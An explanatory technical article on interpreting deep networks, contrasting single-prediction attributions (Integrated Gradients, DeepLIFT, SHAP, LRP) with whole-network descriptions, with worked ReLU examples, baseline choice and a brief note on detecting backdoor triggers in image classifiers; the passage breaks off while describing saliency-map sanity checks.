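# Explaining single predictions and describing whole networks: sample-aware and sample-agnostic interpretation of deep networks

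## What is the difference between explaining one prediction and describing a whole network?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple operations arranged in layers. It takes a list of numbers, called input features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application, and returns one or more numbers, such as the probability that the image contains a dog or the applicant's credit score. Its output depends on its parameters, mostly weights that multiply the numbers passing through the network. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. There can be a great many weights, as in AlexNet, an image classifier with 62 million (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*). Someone can therefore have every parameter and still not know why one applicant's score was low, or how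 the score depends on income in general. These are different questions, and methods for answering the first are much more developed than methods for answering the second.

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, write the basic building block of such networks in a form equivalent to

f(x) = W2 φ(W1x + b1) + b2.

Here x is the input, W1 and W2 are tables of weights, and b1 and b2 are lists of constants called biases. The function φ acts on each number separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the bend at zero, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

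The gradient of a network at an input is the list of its slopes there, meaning how fast the output changes as each feature increases slightly. A feature's contribution is the part of the output that the feature accounts for. A feature with a steep slope may contribute nothing if its value is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of each feature's contribution to the prediction at one input, measured against a baseline. The baseline is a second input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image. Integrated Gradients, the method introduced in that paper, and DeepLIFT both produce such lists.

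### With an input and without one

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as a mapping from a network and an input to scores. This gives a sample-aware explanation, written A(f, x), where f is the network and x is the input. A sample-agnostic description, G(f), is a function of the network alone. The two are usually called "local" and "global", respectively. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms in the standard way. Global techniques aim to explain the overall decision logic, while local techniques aim to explain the prediction for one input or a small neighbourhood of it.

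*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) makes the contrast exact for classifiers with yes-or-no features. A local query takes a model and an input, while a global query takes only the model, and its conditions must hold for every possible input. One such query concerns sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that, once fixed, determine the output whatever values the other features take. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a salary or a guarantor. For an applicant with a salary and no guarantor, the salary alone is a sufficient reason. It isn't sufficient for the model as a whole, because the decision for an applicant without a salary depends on whether they have a guarantor. The guarantor feature alone fails in the same way, so the only global sufficient reason is the pair.

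Taken literally, G(f) has a trivial solution, the complete list of weights, which depends only on the network and leaves nothing out. But people want a description that is short enough to understand and also faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. Researchers disagree about how short it must be. Zhang and colleagues would count a linear model with a huge number of features as interpretable, provided the features mean something to people, and they say the same of the Linux source code. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* reserves "entirely interpretable" for very sparse regressions and very short decision trees, if the phrase applies to anything. The stricter standard seems more useful for deep networks, since the looser one comes close to accepting the weights themselves.

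### Why linear models never raised the problem

Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, explain the distinction with the ordinary linear model,

ŷ = β0 + β1x1 + … + βpxp.

The coefficients β1 to βp, which hold for every input, are the global description. The local explanation consists of the contributions β1x1 to βpxp, which add up, with the constant, to the prediction for one case. For example, if ŷ = 1 + 3x1 − 2x2, the contributions at the input (0.9, 0.2) are 2.7 and −0.4, and the prediction is 3.3. With the same coefficients, the contributions at (0.1, 0.8) are 0.3 and −1.6, and the prediction is −0.3. Multiplying the coefficients by the feature values explains any case, and dividing a single case's contributions by its feature values recovers the coefficients, as long as no feature is zero.

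Sundararajan and colleagues call the gradient a deep network's natural analogue of a linear model's coefficients, and they call gradient times feature value a reasonable starting point for attribution. But coefficients also describe the whole linear model, because its gradient is the same at every input. A deep network's gradient depends on the input, so the gradient at one input doesn't describe the whole network.

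A network with two ReLU units is enough to show this:

f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2| = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1),

with both inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1. When x1 is the larger input, the first unit passes on the difference and the second gives zero. When x2 is larger, the units swap roles.

| Input (x1, x2) | First unit | Second unit | Output | Gradient | Gradient × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
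| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 0.8, −0.3 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | (1, −1) | 0.9, −0.8 |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−1, 1) | −0.3, 0.8 |

The diagonal x1 = x2 divides the square of possible inputs into two triangles. Each is a linear region, a part of the input space on which the network is a linear model, so the earlier method still works there and the last column adds up to the output. The same coefficients don't work on both sides of the diagonal, because raising x1 raises the output when x1 is the larger input and lowers it when x1 is the smaller. A coefficient of +1 for x1 is therefore wrong on one half of the square, −1 is wrong on the other, and their average, 0, is wrong on both.

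This network does have a good sample-agnostic description, which is that its output is the distance between the two inputs, but that description doesn't give one number per feature. A reader can get it from the formula here, but nobody could do that for a network with 62 million weights.

### Most "global" methods need a dataset

Most methods called "global" belong to a third case, G(f, data), which lies between A(f, x) and G(f). According to *Methods Overview*, global methods describe "the average behavior of a machine learning model across a dataset". Permutation feature importance, a typical method of this kind, shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error grows. The result depends on which examples were used, though it doesn't refer to any particular one.

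In the two-unit network, the average slope with respect to x1 is 0 over the whole square, +1 over a dataset in which x1 is always larger, and −1 over the opposite dataset, although the network is the same in all three cases. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, object to dataset-based descriptions for roughly this reason, that features drawn from a dataset bias the explanation towards that dataset. The objection is sound, but someone who wants to know how a network behaves on the cases it will actually meet has good reason to average over those cases. *Methods Overview* also counts the link to the data as an advantage for learning about the data themselves.

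A description that strictly satisfies G(f) has to come from the parameters, without running the network on examples. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives a language model another network's weights as text, with no way to run that network, and compares the task to reading a program rather than observing a computation. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) changes the network to make its weights easier to interpret. Its layers multiply two weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU, so the whole layer can be analysed with linear algebra on its weights. Part of the motive for working from weights is doubt about methods that rely on data. The usual tool for finding features inside a language model is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on the model's internal activity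 over a dataset to re-express that activity as a larger set of rarely active features. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) points to open questions about how far such features depend on that dataset and how they behave outside it.

A variant of the running example shows what is at stake. Consider

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1) + 2 ReLU(x2 − x1) − 1.

The functions f and g agree at every point on the square, so any method that only compares outputs there must describe them identically. At (0, 3), outside the square, f gives 3 and g gives 5. The weights show that the functions differ, even without evaluating a point outside the square.

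Reading only the weights can also mislead. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares connections read from a language model's weights with the circuit active on one prompt, "The team completed all". Two strong connections between internal features appeared in both. But for one of those features, the words with the strongest direct weight connections included "Penh" and "Gaulle", which had nothing to do with what the feature responded to. Its real source was another internal feature, to which the weights also showed a very strong link. Someone reading only the weights would have had to know which of the two strong signals to trust.

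A method's category depends on the information it uses, though the object it studies can suggest a different one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes single weights, but its descriptions are dataset-based because they come from finding the texts on which removing a weight changes the model's predictions. Belrose and Rigg's method is on the border between weight-based and dataset-based. They derive a simple approximation to a network from its weights and an assumed bell-shaped distribution of inputs, without using any individual examples. But when they apply it to handwritten digits, they match the distribution's averages and spreads to the real images, so the method uses summary statistics of the data.

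The notation also makes the distinction between one input and many look sharper than it is. Zhang and colleagues treat local and global as the ends of a scale, with "semi-local" explanations of groups of similar inputs in between.

### Access to the network's internals is a separate matter

Koenen and Wright distinguish whether a method explains one prediction or the whole network from whether it needs access to the network's internals. LIME and Integrated Gradients both explain one prediction, but LIME needs only the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, to which it fits a simple model, while Integrated Gradients needs gradients. Partial dependence, a dataset-based method that averages the output over all the features except one, also needs only outputs.

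| What goes in besides the network | Outputs are enough | Needs gradients, activations or weights |
|---|---|---|
| One input | LIME | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
| A dataset | Permutation importance, partial dependence | Sparse autoencoders |
| Nothing | (none) | Analysis of bilinear layers |

Fossemò and colleagues use one technique at both levels. They train networks on people's preferences among recipes, then fit logical rules to the networks' own rankings, either around a particular point or across the whole range of recipes. The two distinctions meet only in the empty cell, where a method would have no examples to run and could use only the weights.

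### Who asks which question

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, hypothesized that the kind of explanation needed depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a specific decision justified, such as the rejection of a loan application, needs a local explanation, while scientific understanding and bias detection call for a global one. This hypothesis has held up reasonably well, with exceptions.

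European law has since addressed the task of explaining single decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the case of a customer in Austria. A mobile phone operator refused the customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which of their personal data were used in the decision and how. It suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over the algorithm does not meet the requirement. The ruling covers automated decisions in general, not just neural networks, but it means that the trivial G(f) is not an adequate answer to an applicant, because a complete description of the system can fail to answer the person's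 question.

A biologist who has trained a network to predict, for example, which stretches of DNA a protein binds to has little interest in the prediction for any one stretch and wants a rule that holds across them. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) reports that global interpretations are more common for discovery because they reflect all of the data. It makes an exception for precision medicine, where the discovery may be the set of genetic markers that matter for an individual patient.

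An auditor checks whether a model depends on features that nobody intended it to use. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) recommends global interpretability for finding out whether a model is biased or has learned an image artefact instead of the objects in the images, but adds that people usually settle for case-by-case explanations because global ones are so hard to obtain. Case-by-case explanations are a poor substitute for an auditor, since explaining a case can reveal a dependence only if it is active in that case.

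Backdoors are the extreme example. An attacker can train an image classifier to behave normally except when a certain small pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. Even an accurate map of which pixels mattered in a clean image can't show the trigger, because the trigger isn't there. Akhtar and Jalwana tried a method that doesn't start from a particular picture. It nudges randomly drawn points towards inputs that the classifier assigns to a chosen class, and accumulates the gradients along the way into a single image for that class. With compromised classifiers, the resulting images contained traces of the trigger, though a person still has to recognise the pattern as out of place.

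## How do Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explain a single prediction?

In the two-unit network |x1 − x2|, gradient times feature value added up to the output at every input. A network with one input and one ReLU is enough to break that method:

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Saturation occurs when a network's output levels off before the input reaches the value being explained. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has only one feature, x. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times value, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 has raised the output by 1.

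Removing features one at a time has the same problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the DeepLIFT paper, describes a network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter. Gradients can also overstate an input's importance. For the unit ReLU(x − 10), the gradient times the value of x is 0 when x is just under 10 and jumps to about 10 when x is just over it, though the output barely changes.

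Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT avoid both problems by accounting for the whole change in output between a baseline and the input. Suppose the baseline for s is x = 0. Between this baseline and the input x = 2, the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope, 1/2, by the distance, 2, and gives x an attribution of 1. DeepLIFT uses only the values at the two endpoints. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the changes is 1/2. The two minus signs in the formula for s cancel, so x again gets an attribution of 1/2 × 2 = 1.

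### Integrated Gradients

Let F be the network, x the input and x′ the baseline. The points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1, form a straight line from the baseline to the input. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance the feature moves.

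These attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), which is the completeness property, and the proof is short. Write h(α) for the output at the point α of the way along the line, so that h(0) = F(x′) and h(1) = F(x). As α grows, each feature moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ,

with the slopes taken at the current point. Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the left side into F(x) − F(x′) and the right side into the sum of the attributions. The bends in a ReLU network do no harm as long as the line merely crosses them, because isolated points add nothing to an integral.

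In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

For s at x = 2, ten points give 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98, if the slope at the bend counts as 0. Completeness gives the correct total in advance, so anyone can check whether m is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

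They used axioms to choose the method because they could not devise an experiment that separated an attribution method's mistakes from a network's own odd behaviour. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Gradient times value violates this axiom for s. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because features that don't change get 0, so the feature that does change gets the whole difference in output. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input, even if they are wired differently. Integrated Gradients satisfies this too, since it uses only the slopes of the function.

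Besides the straight line, any path that takes each feature steadily from its baseline value to its final value satisfies these axioms, because it also gives a complete and implementation-invariant attribution. In work on the economics of cost sharing, Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that only such path methods and averages of them remain once two more axioms are added: a feature that the function ignores gets 0, and the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but they acknowledge that averaging over several paths can do so as well.

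Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a blog post about attribution between a network's hidden layers, gives a different reason for the straight line. A hidden layer's activity is a list of numbers that can be written equally well in rotated coordinates. If one of the new axes points along the activity itself, that axis should get all the credit, and the post sketches a proof that only the straight line guarantees this. A commenter rejected completeness, doubting that any sensible method can achieve it. The objection has some force where features interact, because completeness then requires dividing up an effect that no feature produced alone.

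The attributions can still help find faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that classified questions by the type of answer they called for, and found that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. A flaw in the architecture forced atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds to contribute identically.

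### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, without the intermediate points, and records the value of every unit both times. For a unit t, Δt is its value on the input minus its value on the baseline. DeepLIFT divides Δt among the units that feed into t, in contributions C that must add up to Δt. For the network's output, this requirement is completeness again.

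Dividing a contribution by the change that produced it gives a multiplier, m(x→t) = C(x→t)/Δx. It plays the part of a slope, but over the whole step from baseline to input. Multipliers combine through a chain rule. If the features xᵢ feed a layer of units yⱼ, which feed an output z, then

m(xᵢ→z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) m(yⱼ→z).

The contributions still sum to Δz. Multiplying each m(xᵢ→yⱼ) by Δxᵢ and summing over the features gives Δyⱼ for each unit in the middle layer, and multiplying each Δyⱼ by m(yⱼ→z) and summing over the units gives Δz. One backward pass through the network gives the multipliers for all features, much as it does for gradients.

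DeepLIFT uses a different rule to choose the multipliers for each kind of operation. The Linear rule covers weighted sums. For y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the contribution of xᵢ is wᵢΔxᵢ. The bias b is constant, so it drops out and receives no credit. The Rescale rule covers functions of a single number, such as ReLU, and sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to 0, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient instead.

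The RevealCancel rule is an alternative to Rescale for cases in which opposing influences cancel inside a unit. It splits Δx into the sum of the positive influences, Δx⁺, and the sum of the negative ones, Δx⁻. For y = φ(x), with baseline value x⁰, the effect of the positive part is

Δy⁺ = ½[φ(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − φ(x⁰)] + ½[φ(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − φ(x⁰ + Δx⁻)].

Δy⁺ is the average of the positive part's effect when it is added before the negative part and its effect when it is added after. The formula for Δy⁻ swaps the two parts.

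The minimum of two numbers shows the difference. A network can compute it as

min(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2).

At the input (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), the output is 1. The ReLU's input goes from 0 to −2 while its output stays at 0, so its Rescale multiplier is 0. Only the direct link from x1 contributes, so the attributions are (1, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the same result because x1 is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline to the input.

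With RevealCancel, the ReLU receives a positive influence of 1 from x1 and a negative influence of −3 from x2. If the positive influence is added first, it raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1. If it is added second, it raises the ReLU's input from −3 to −2, and the output stays at 0. Its average contribution is therefore 1/2. The same reasoning gives an average contribution of −1/2 for the negative influence. Since the formula subtracts the ReLU, x1 gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and x2 gets −(−1/2) = 1/2.

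Shrikumar and colleagues regard (1, 0) as misleading because a minimum depends on both inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same input and call the preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. Which answer is better depends on what the reader wants to know. A small change to x2 would not have changed the output, but replacing x2 with its baseline value would have reduced the output to 0.

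Completeness can also distort comparisons between inputs when the output is a probability. Suppose a network adds two features and converts the total into a probability, with a baseline of 0.5. If one feature alone raises the probability to nearly 1, it gets an attribution of about 0.5. If both features are that large, the probability still can't exceed 1, so each gets only about 0.25. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues explain the total before it is converted rather than the probability.

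### The digit and DNA experiments

The DeepLIFT paper supports its method with two experiments. In the first, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to 99.2% accuracy on test images. They then used attributions to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. They scored every pixel for both digits and erased those that favoured the original digit most, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. Over 1,000 images, they measured how far the network's log-odds moved towards the new digit.

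DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than the gradient-based methods, but it did worse when some layers used Rescale. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times value, and using ten points along the line gave much the same results as using five. This suggests that saturation, the problem both methods address, is uncommon on MNIST, so the experiment is a weak test of how well they handle it.

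The DNA experiment is a better test because its designers chose the patterns that determine the correct answers. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of two motifs, short patterns to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. Equal numbers of sequences contained both motifs, only GATA1's, only TAL1's and neither. One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: detecting whether a sequence contained both motifs, GATA1's motif, or TAL1's motif. A good attribution should give TAL1's motif a high score for the TAL1 and joint tasks and a low score for the GATA1 task.

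The joint task resembles a minimum because the answer is yes only if both motifs are present. As the min(x1, x2) example suggests, gradient times value, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale all sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a score of zero or less in sequences that contained both motifs. Using RevealCancel on the final, fully connected layer removed these misses. Guided backpropagation, an older method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, also avoided them, but it wrongly credited TAL1's motif in the GATA1 task.

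The best version of DeepLIFT differed between the two experiments. Using RevealCancel at every layer worked best on the digits, but on DNA it picked up noise, and Shrikumar and colleagues preferred Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. Their explanation is plausible. A detector that stays off may have received only noise, but RevealCancel can still give credit to parts of that input. Users therefore have to choose a rule as well as a baseline, and on real data they have no planted motifs to guide them.

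### Does it matter how the network computes the function?

The main objection to DeepLIFT is that it breaks implementation invariance. For inputs that are never negative, a counterexample from Sundararajan and colleagues comes down to the networks

p(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) and q(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2).

They compute the same function. If x1 is at least 1, the inner ReLU in q changes nothing, and if x1 is smaller, both outputs are 0. Both give 1 at the input (3, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0).

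| Method | Attributions for p | Attributions for q |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

In p, the input to the only ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, which gives a multiplier of 1/2 for both features. In q, the constant 1 affects only the inner ReLU, whose multiplier is 2/3, while the outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1. The chain rule for gradients holds at every point, but DeepLIFT's multipliers average over a step at each unit separately, and a product of averages isn't generally the average of the product. Training could end at either set of weights depending on something as incidental as the random starting point, so differences between their attributions reflect something that doesn't affect any prediction.

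DeepLIFT's developers, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), acknowledge in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that the method may not always be preferable for this reason, but they also report that it is much faster. Scoring hidden units in an MNIST network took DeepLIFT about 14 to 15 seconds, while Integrated Gradients took 564 seconds with 10 points and 1,083 with 100. These times somewhat exaggerate DeepLIFT's advantage, because their code for Integrated Gradients processed one image at a time, and they say that better batching would speed it up.

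The other defence is that the two methods usually agree. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that DeepLIFT with Rescale is the usual gradient calculation, except that the ratio Δy/Δx replaces the slope at each nonlinear unit. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network along the line, while DeepLIFT averages the slope at each unit and then combines the results. In a network with a single layer of ReLUs and a weighted sum on top, the two agree exactly, because the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate along the line. They can differ only in deeper networks, such as q.

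Ancona and colleagues compared the two methods by setting random groups of features to zero and measuring how well each group's total attribution tracked the change in output. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT gave very similar results on image and text networks, except for a text network whose units multiply one another's outputs. For example, the function ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2) outputs 1 at (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). This form of DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2, while Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to the correct total of 1.

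Agreement between methods on MNIST is weaker evidence than it looks, because methods that differ on saturated units will agree wherever saturation is rare. In the 2018 experiment, the researchers reset the 10% of hidden units that had moved furthest from their baseline values, and compared the actual change in output with the change that the attributions predicted. In the second convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with Rescale, and the plain gradient times the difference from baseline all had an average error of about 255. DeepLIFT with its default settings, which use RevealCancel on fully connected layers, had an average error of 146.

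Many people who run DeepLIFT can't use RevealCancel, which fixes the problem with the minimum. kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the method's code repository, lists three alternative implementations that support more kinds of network, but none of them includes RevealCancel. Captum's *deep lift*, the documentation for one of the three, confirms that Captum implements only Rescale, and recommends DeepLIFT over Integrated Gradients for large datasets because it is significantly faster. Integrated Gradients seems the safer choice for justifying a decision about a person, since a score that depended on how the network happened to be wired would be hard to defend. DeepLIFT makes more sense for scoring thousands of DNA sequences against many baselines each.

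### Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, divide a payoff among players. The players join the game one by one, and each player's share is the amount by which the payoff changes when they join, averaged over all possible orders. For a network with M features, write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. The share of feature i is then

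φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which takes v(S) to be the expected output given the values of the features in S. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions account for the whole output, absent features get 0, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model makes that feature count for more or leaves its effect unchanged. The theorem leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. One can fill in absent features from a baseline distribution or condition on the features that are present, and as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out, the two agree in general only if the features are independent.

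Both methods are closely related to Shapley values. Integrated Gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method of cost sharing, in which all the players join gradually and at the same time. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule calculates Shapley values inside each unit for a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. Exact Shapley values for a whole network are impractical to compute for most inputs, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Deep SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for small components and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. They also asked 52 people to divide $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and were paid as a group for the best score. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0, and people's answers matched SHAP much better than they matched DeepLIFT or LIME.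 This result is evidence about what people consider fair, not about what a network computes.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also works backwards from the output. It treats the output as a quantity of relevance and divides each unit's relevance among the units below it in proportion to their weighted inputs. In its common ε form, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that this form is the same as gradient times value for networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. It is also the same as DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline if the network has no biases and its nonlinear units output 0 when their input is 0. The saturated network s has a ReLU with a bias, and ε-LRP gives x no credit there, because it matches gradient times value. Sundararajan and colleagues had grouped LRP with DeepLIFT as passing the sensitivity test but failing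 implementation invariance. The results probably conflict because they concern different versions of LRP, which treat biases differently, so a result about "LRP" means little unless the rule is stated.

### Choosing the baseline

In the running example, f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|, the output at (1, 0.5) is 0.5. With baseline (0, 0), x1 stays larger than x2 along the line from the baseline to the input, so the slopes are 1 and −1. Integrated Gradients multiplies them by the distances from the baseline, 1 and 0.5, which gives attributions of (1, −0.5). With baseline (0.5, 0.5), only x1 differs from the baseline, by 0.5, so the attributions are (0.5, 0). DeepLIFT with Rescale gives the same attributions for both baselines, as it always does with one layer of ReLUs.

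| Baseline | Output at baseline | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.33, −0.17 | −0.5, 0 |

Every row is complete, and none is wrong. The attributions from (0, 0) explain how the output differs from that of an empty input: x1 raised the distance by 1 and x2 lowered it by 0.5. Those from (0.5, 0.5) explain why the two inputs differ rather than being equal, and x1 receives all the attribution because only x1 changed from its baseline value. From (0, 1), the attribution for x1 changes sign because x1 and x2 get closer together along most of the line. A reader who sees only "x2: 0" might conclude that the network ignores x2, although changing x2 slightly would change the output.

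Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that gives an output near zero and represents a complete absence of signal. For text, they suggest replacing the list of numbers that represents each word with zeros. The first condition doesn't decide between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) here, since the output is 0 at both. Absence of signal is also hard to define. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, so it is a poor way to represent missing information. But if a patient did have that value, a baseline of 0 would give blood sugar no attribution, because the value would equal the baseline. For the same reason, a black baseline gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale in an image.

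The article compares several replacements, each with a drawback. The valid image furthest from the input avoids ignoring pixels of one particular colour, but it contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy removes detail in a way that people find natural, but it gives more credit to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise may match the input at some pixels, which then get almost no credit.

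One response is to choose a baseline that fits the comparison the user cares about. kundajelab advises keeping the properties that don't matter to the question and scrambling those that do. In genomics, for example, researchers shuffle the letters of the DNA sequence, which preserves its composition and destroys its motifs. kundajelab still calls the choice of an optimal baseline an open problem. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which deals with microscope slides of tissue, takes the baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours. It rejects the all-zero baseline because zero may be meaningful in the network's encoding of the slides, and the dataset average because it tends to favour the more common class.

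This works well when a natural contrast exists, but many problems don't have an obvious one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests attribution methods on a simple chaotic system related to weather. A "null" state of the atmosphere is ambiguous, and the average state may never occur, in which case the network has not been trained on it. The paper suggests using the usual conditions for the date, a reference forecast or another forecast from the same set as the baseline, depending on the purpose. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method avoids such assumptions, and propose that researchers report the baseline along with the scores.

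Another response is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients draws each baseline x′ at random from a distribution, usually the training data, and draws α at random between 0 and 1. It then averages

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)).

Each sample uses a new baseline and a single point on the line, which avoids computing the whole line for every baseline. In the running example, averaging over all baselines in the square gives scores of about (0.25, −0.08) at (1, 0.5). These scores sum to 0.17, which is the output of 0.5 minus the average output of 1/3. Averaging removes the dependence on a single arbitrary baseline, but the scores now depend on the distribution of baselines, and a feature can get a small score because baselines on opposite sides cancel out. The approach is still common in genomics, where *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, from the guide to the tangermeme software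 package, describes averaging DeepLIFT scores over several baseline sequences.

More recent work tries to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews proposals to select baselines that better approximate Shapley values, or to weight candidates by suitability. Its own method defines the baseline by the network's predictions instead of by the input, so users don't have to decide what an empty image looks like, though they still have to decide which prediction counts as neutral.

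Choosing a baseline is harder for hidden layers, where nobody can judge whether a baseline is sensible by looking at it. A post by Apollo Research considers using each unit's average activity over a dataset, but leaves the choice unresolved. The average activity of one layer generally isn't what the network produces from the previous layer's average activity, so attributions from successive layers would not add up consistently.

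## How much does an explanation of one prediction tell us?

An attribution that is correct for one input can mislead readers about a nearby one. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = |x1 − x2|, Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives scores of (0.51, −0.5) at the input (0.51, 0.5). At (0.49, 0.5) it gives (−0.49, 0.5), so both signs flip. The output is 0.01 at both inputs, and each pair of scores adds up to it. Both pairs are correct, because the inputs lie on opposite sides of the diagonal, where the network has opposite slopes.

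Whether an attribution matches what the network computed for one input is therefore a separate question from whether it says anything about other inputs.

### Is it right about this input?

Researchers test attribution methods by changing something that should affect the explanation, or something that shouldn't, and checking whether the explanation changes. They use these indirect tests because trained networks have no known correct explanations to compare against, and writing them would take the understanding that attribution is supposed to provide.

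In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gradually destroyed what working image classifiers had learned. For one classifier, Inception v3, they replaced the weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting near the output and moving towards the input. After each step they drew saliency maps, which are pictures of the pixels' scores, and compared them with the originals. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

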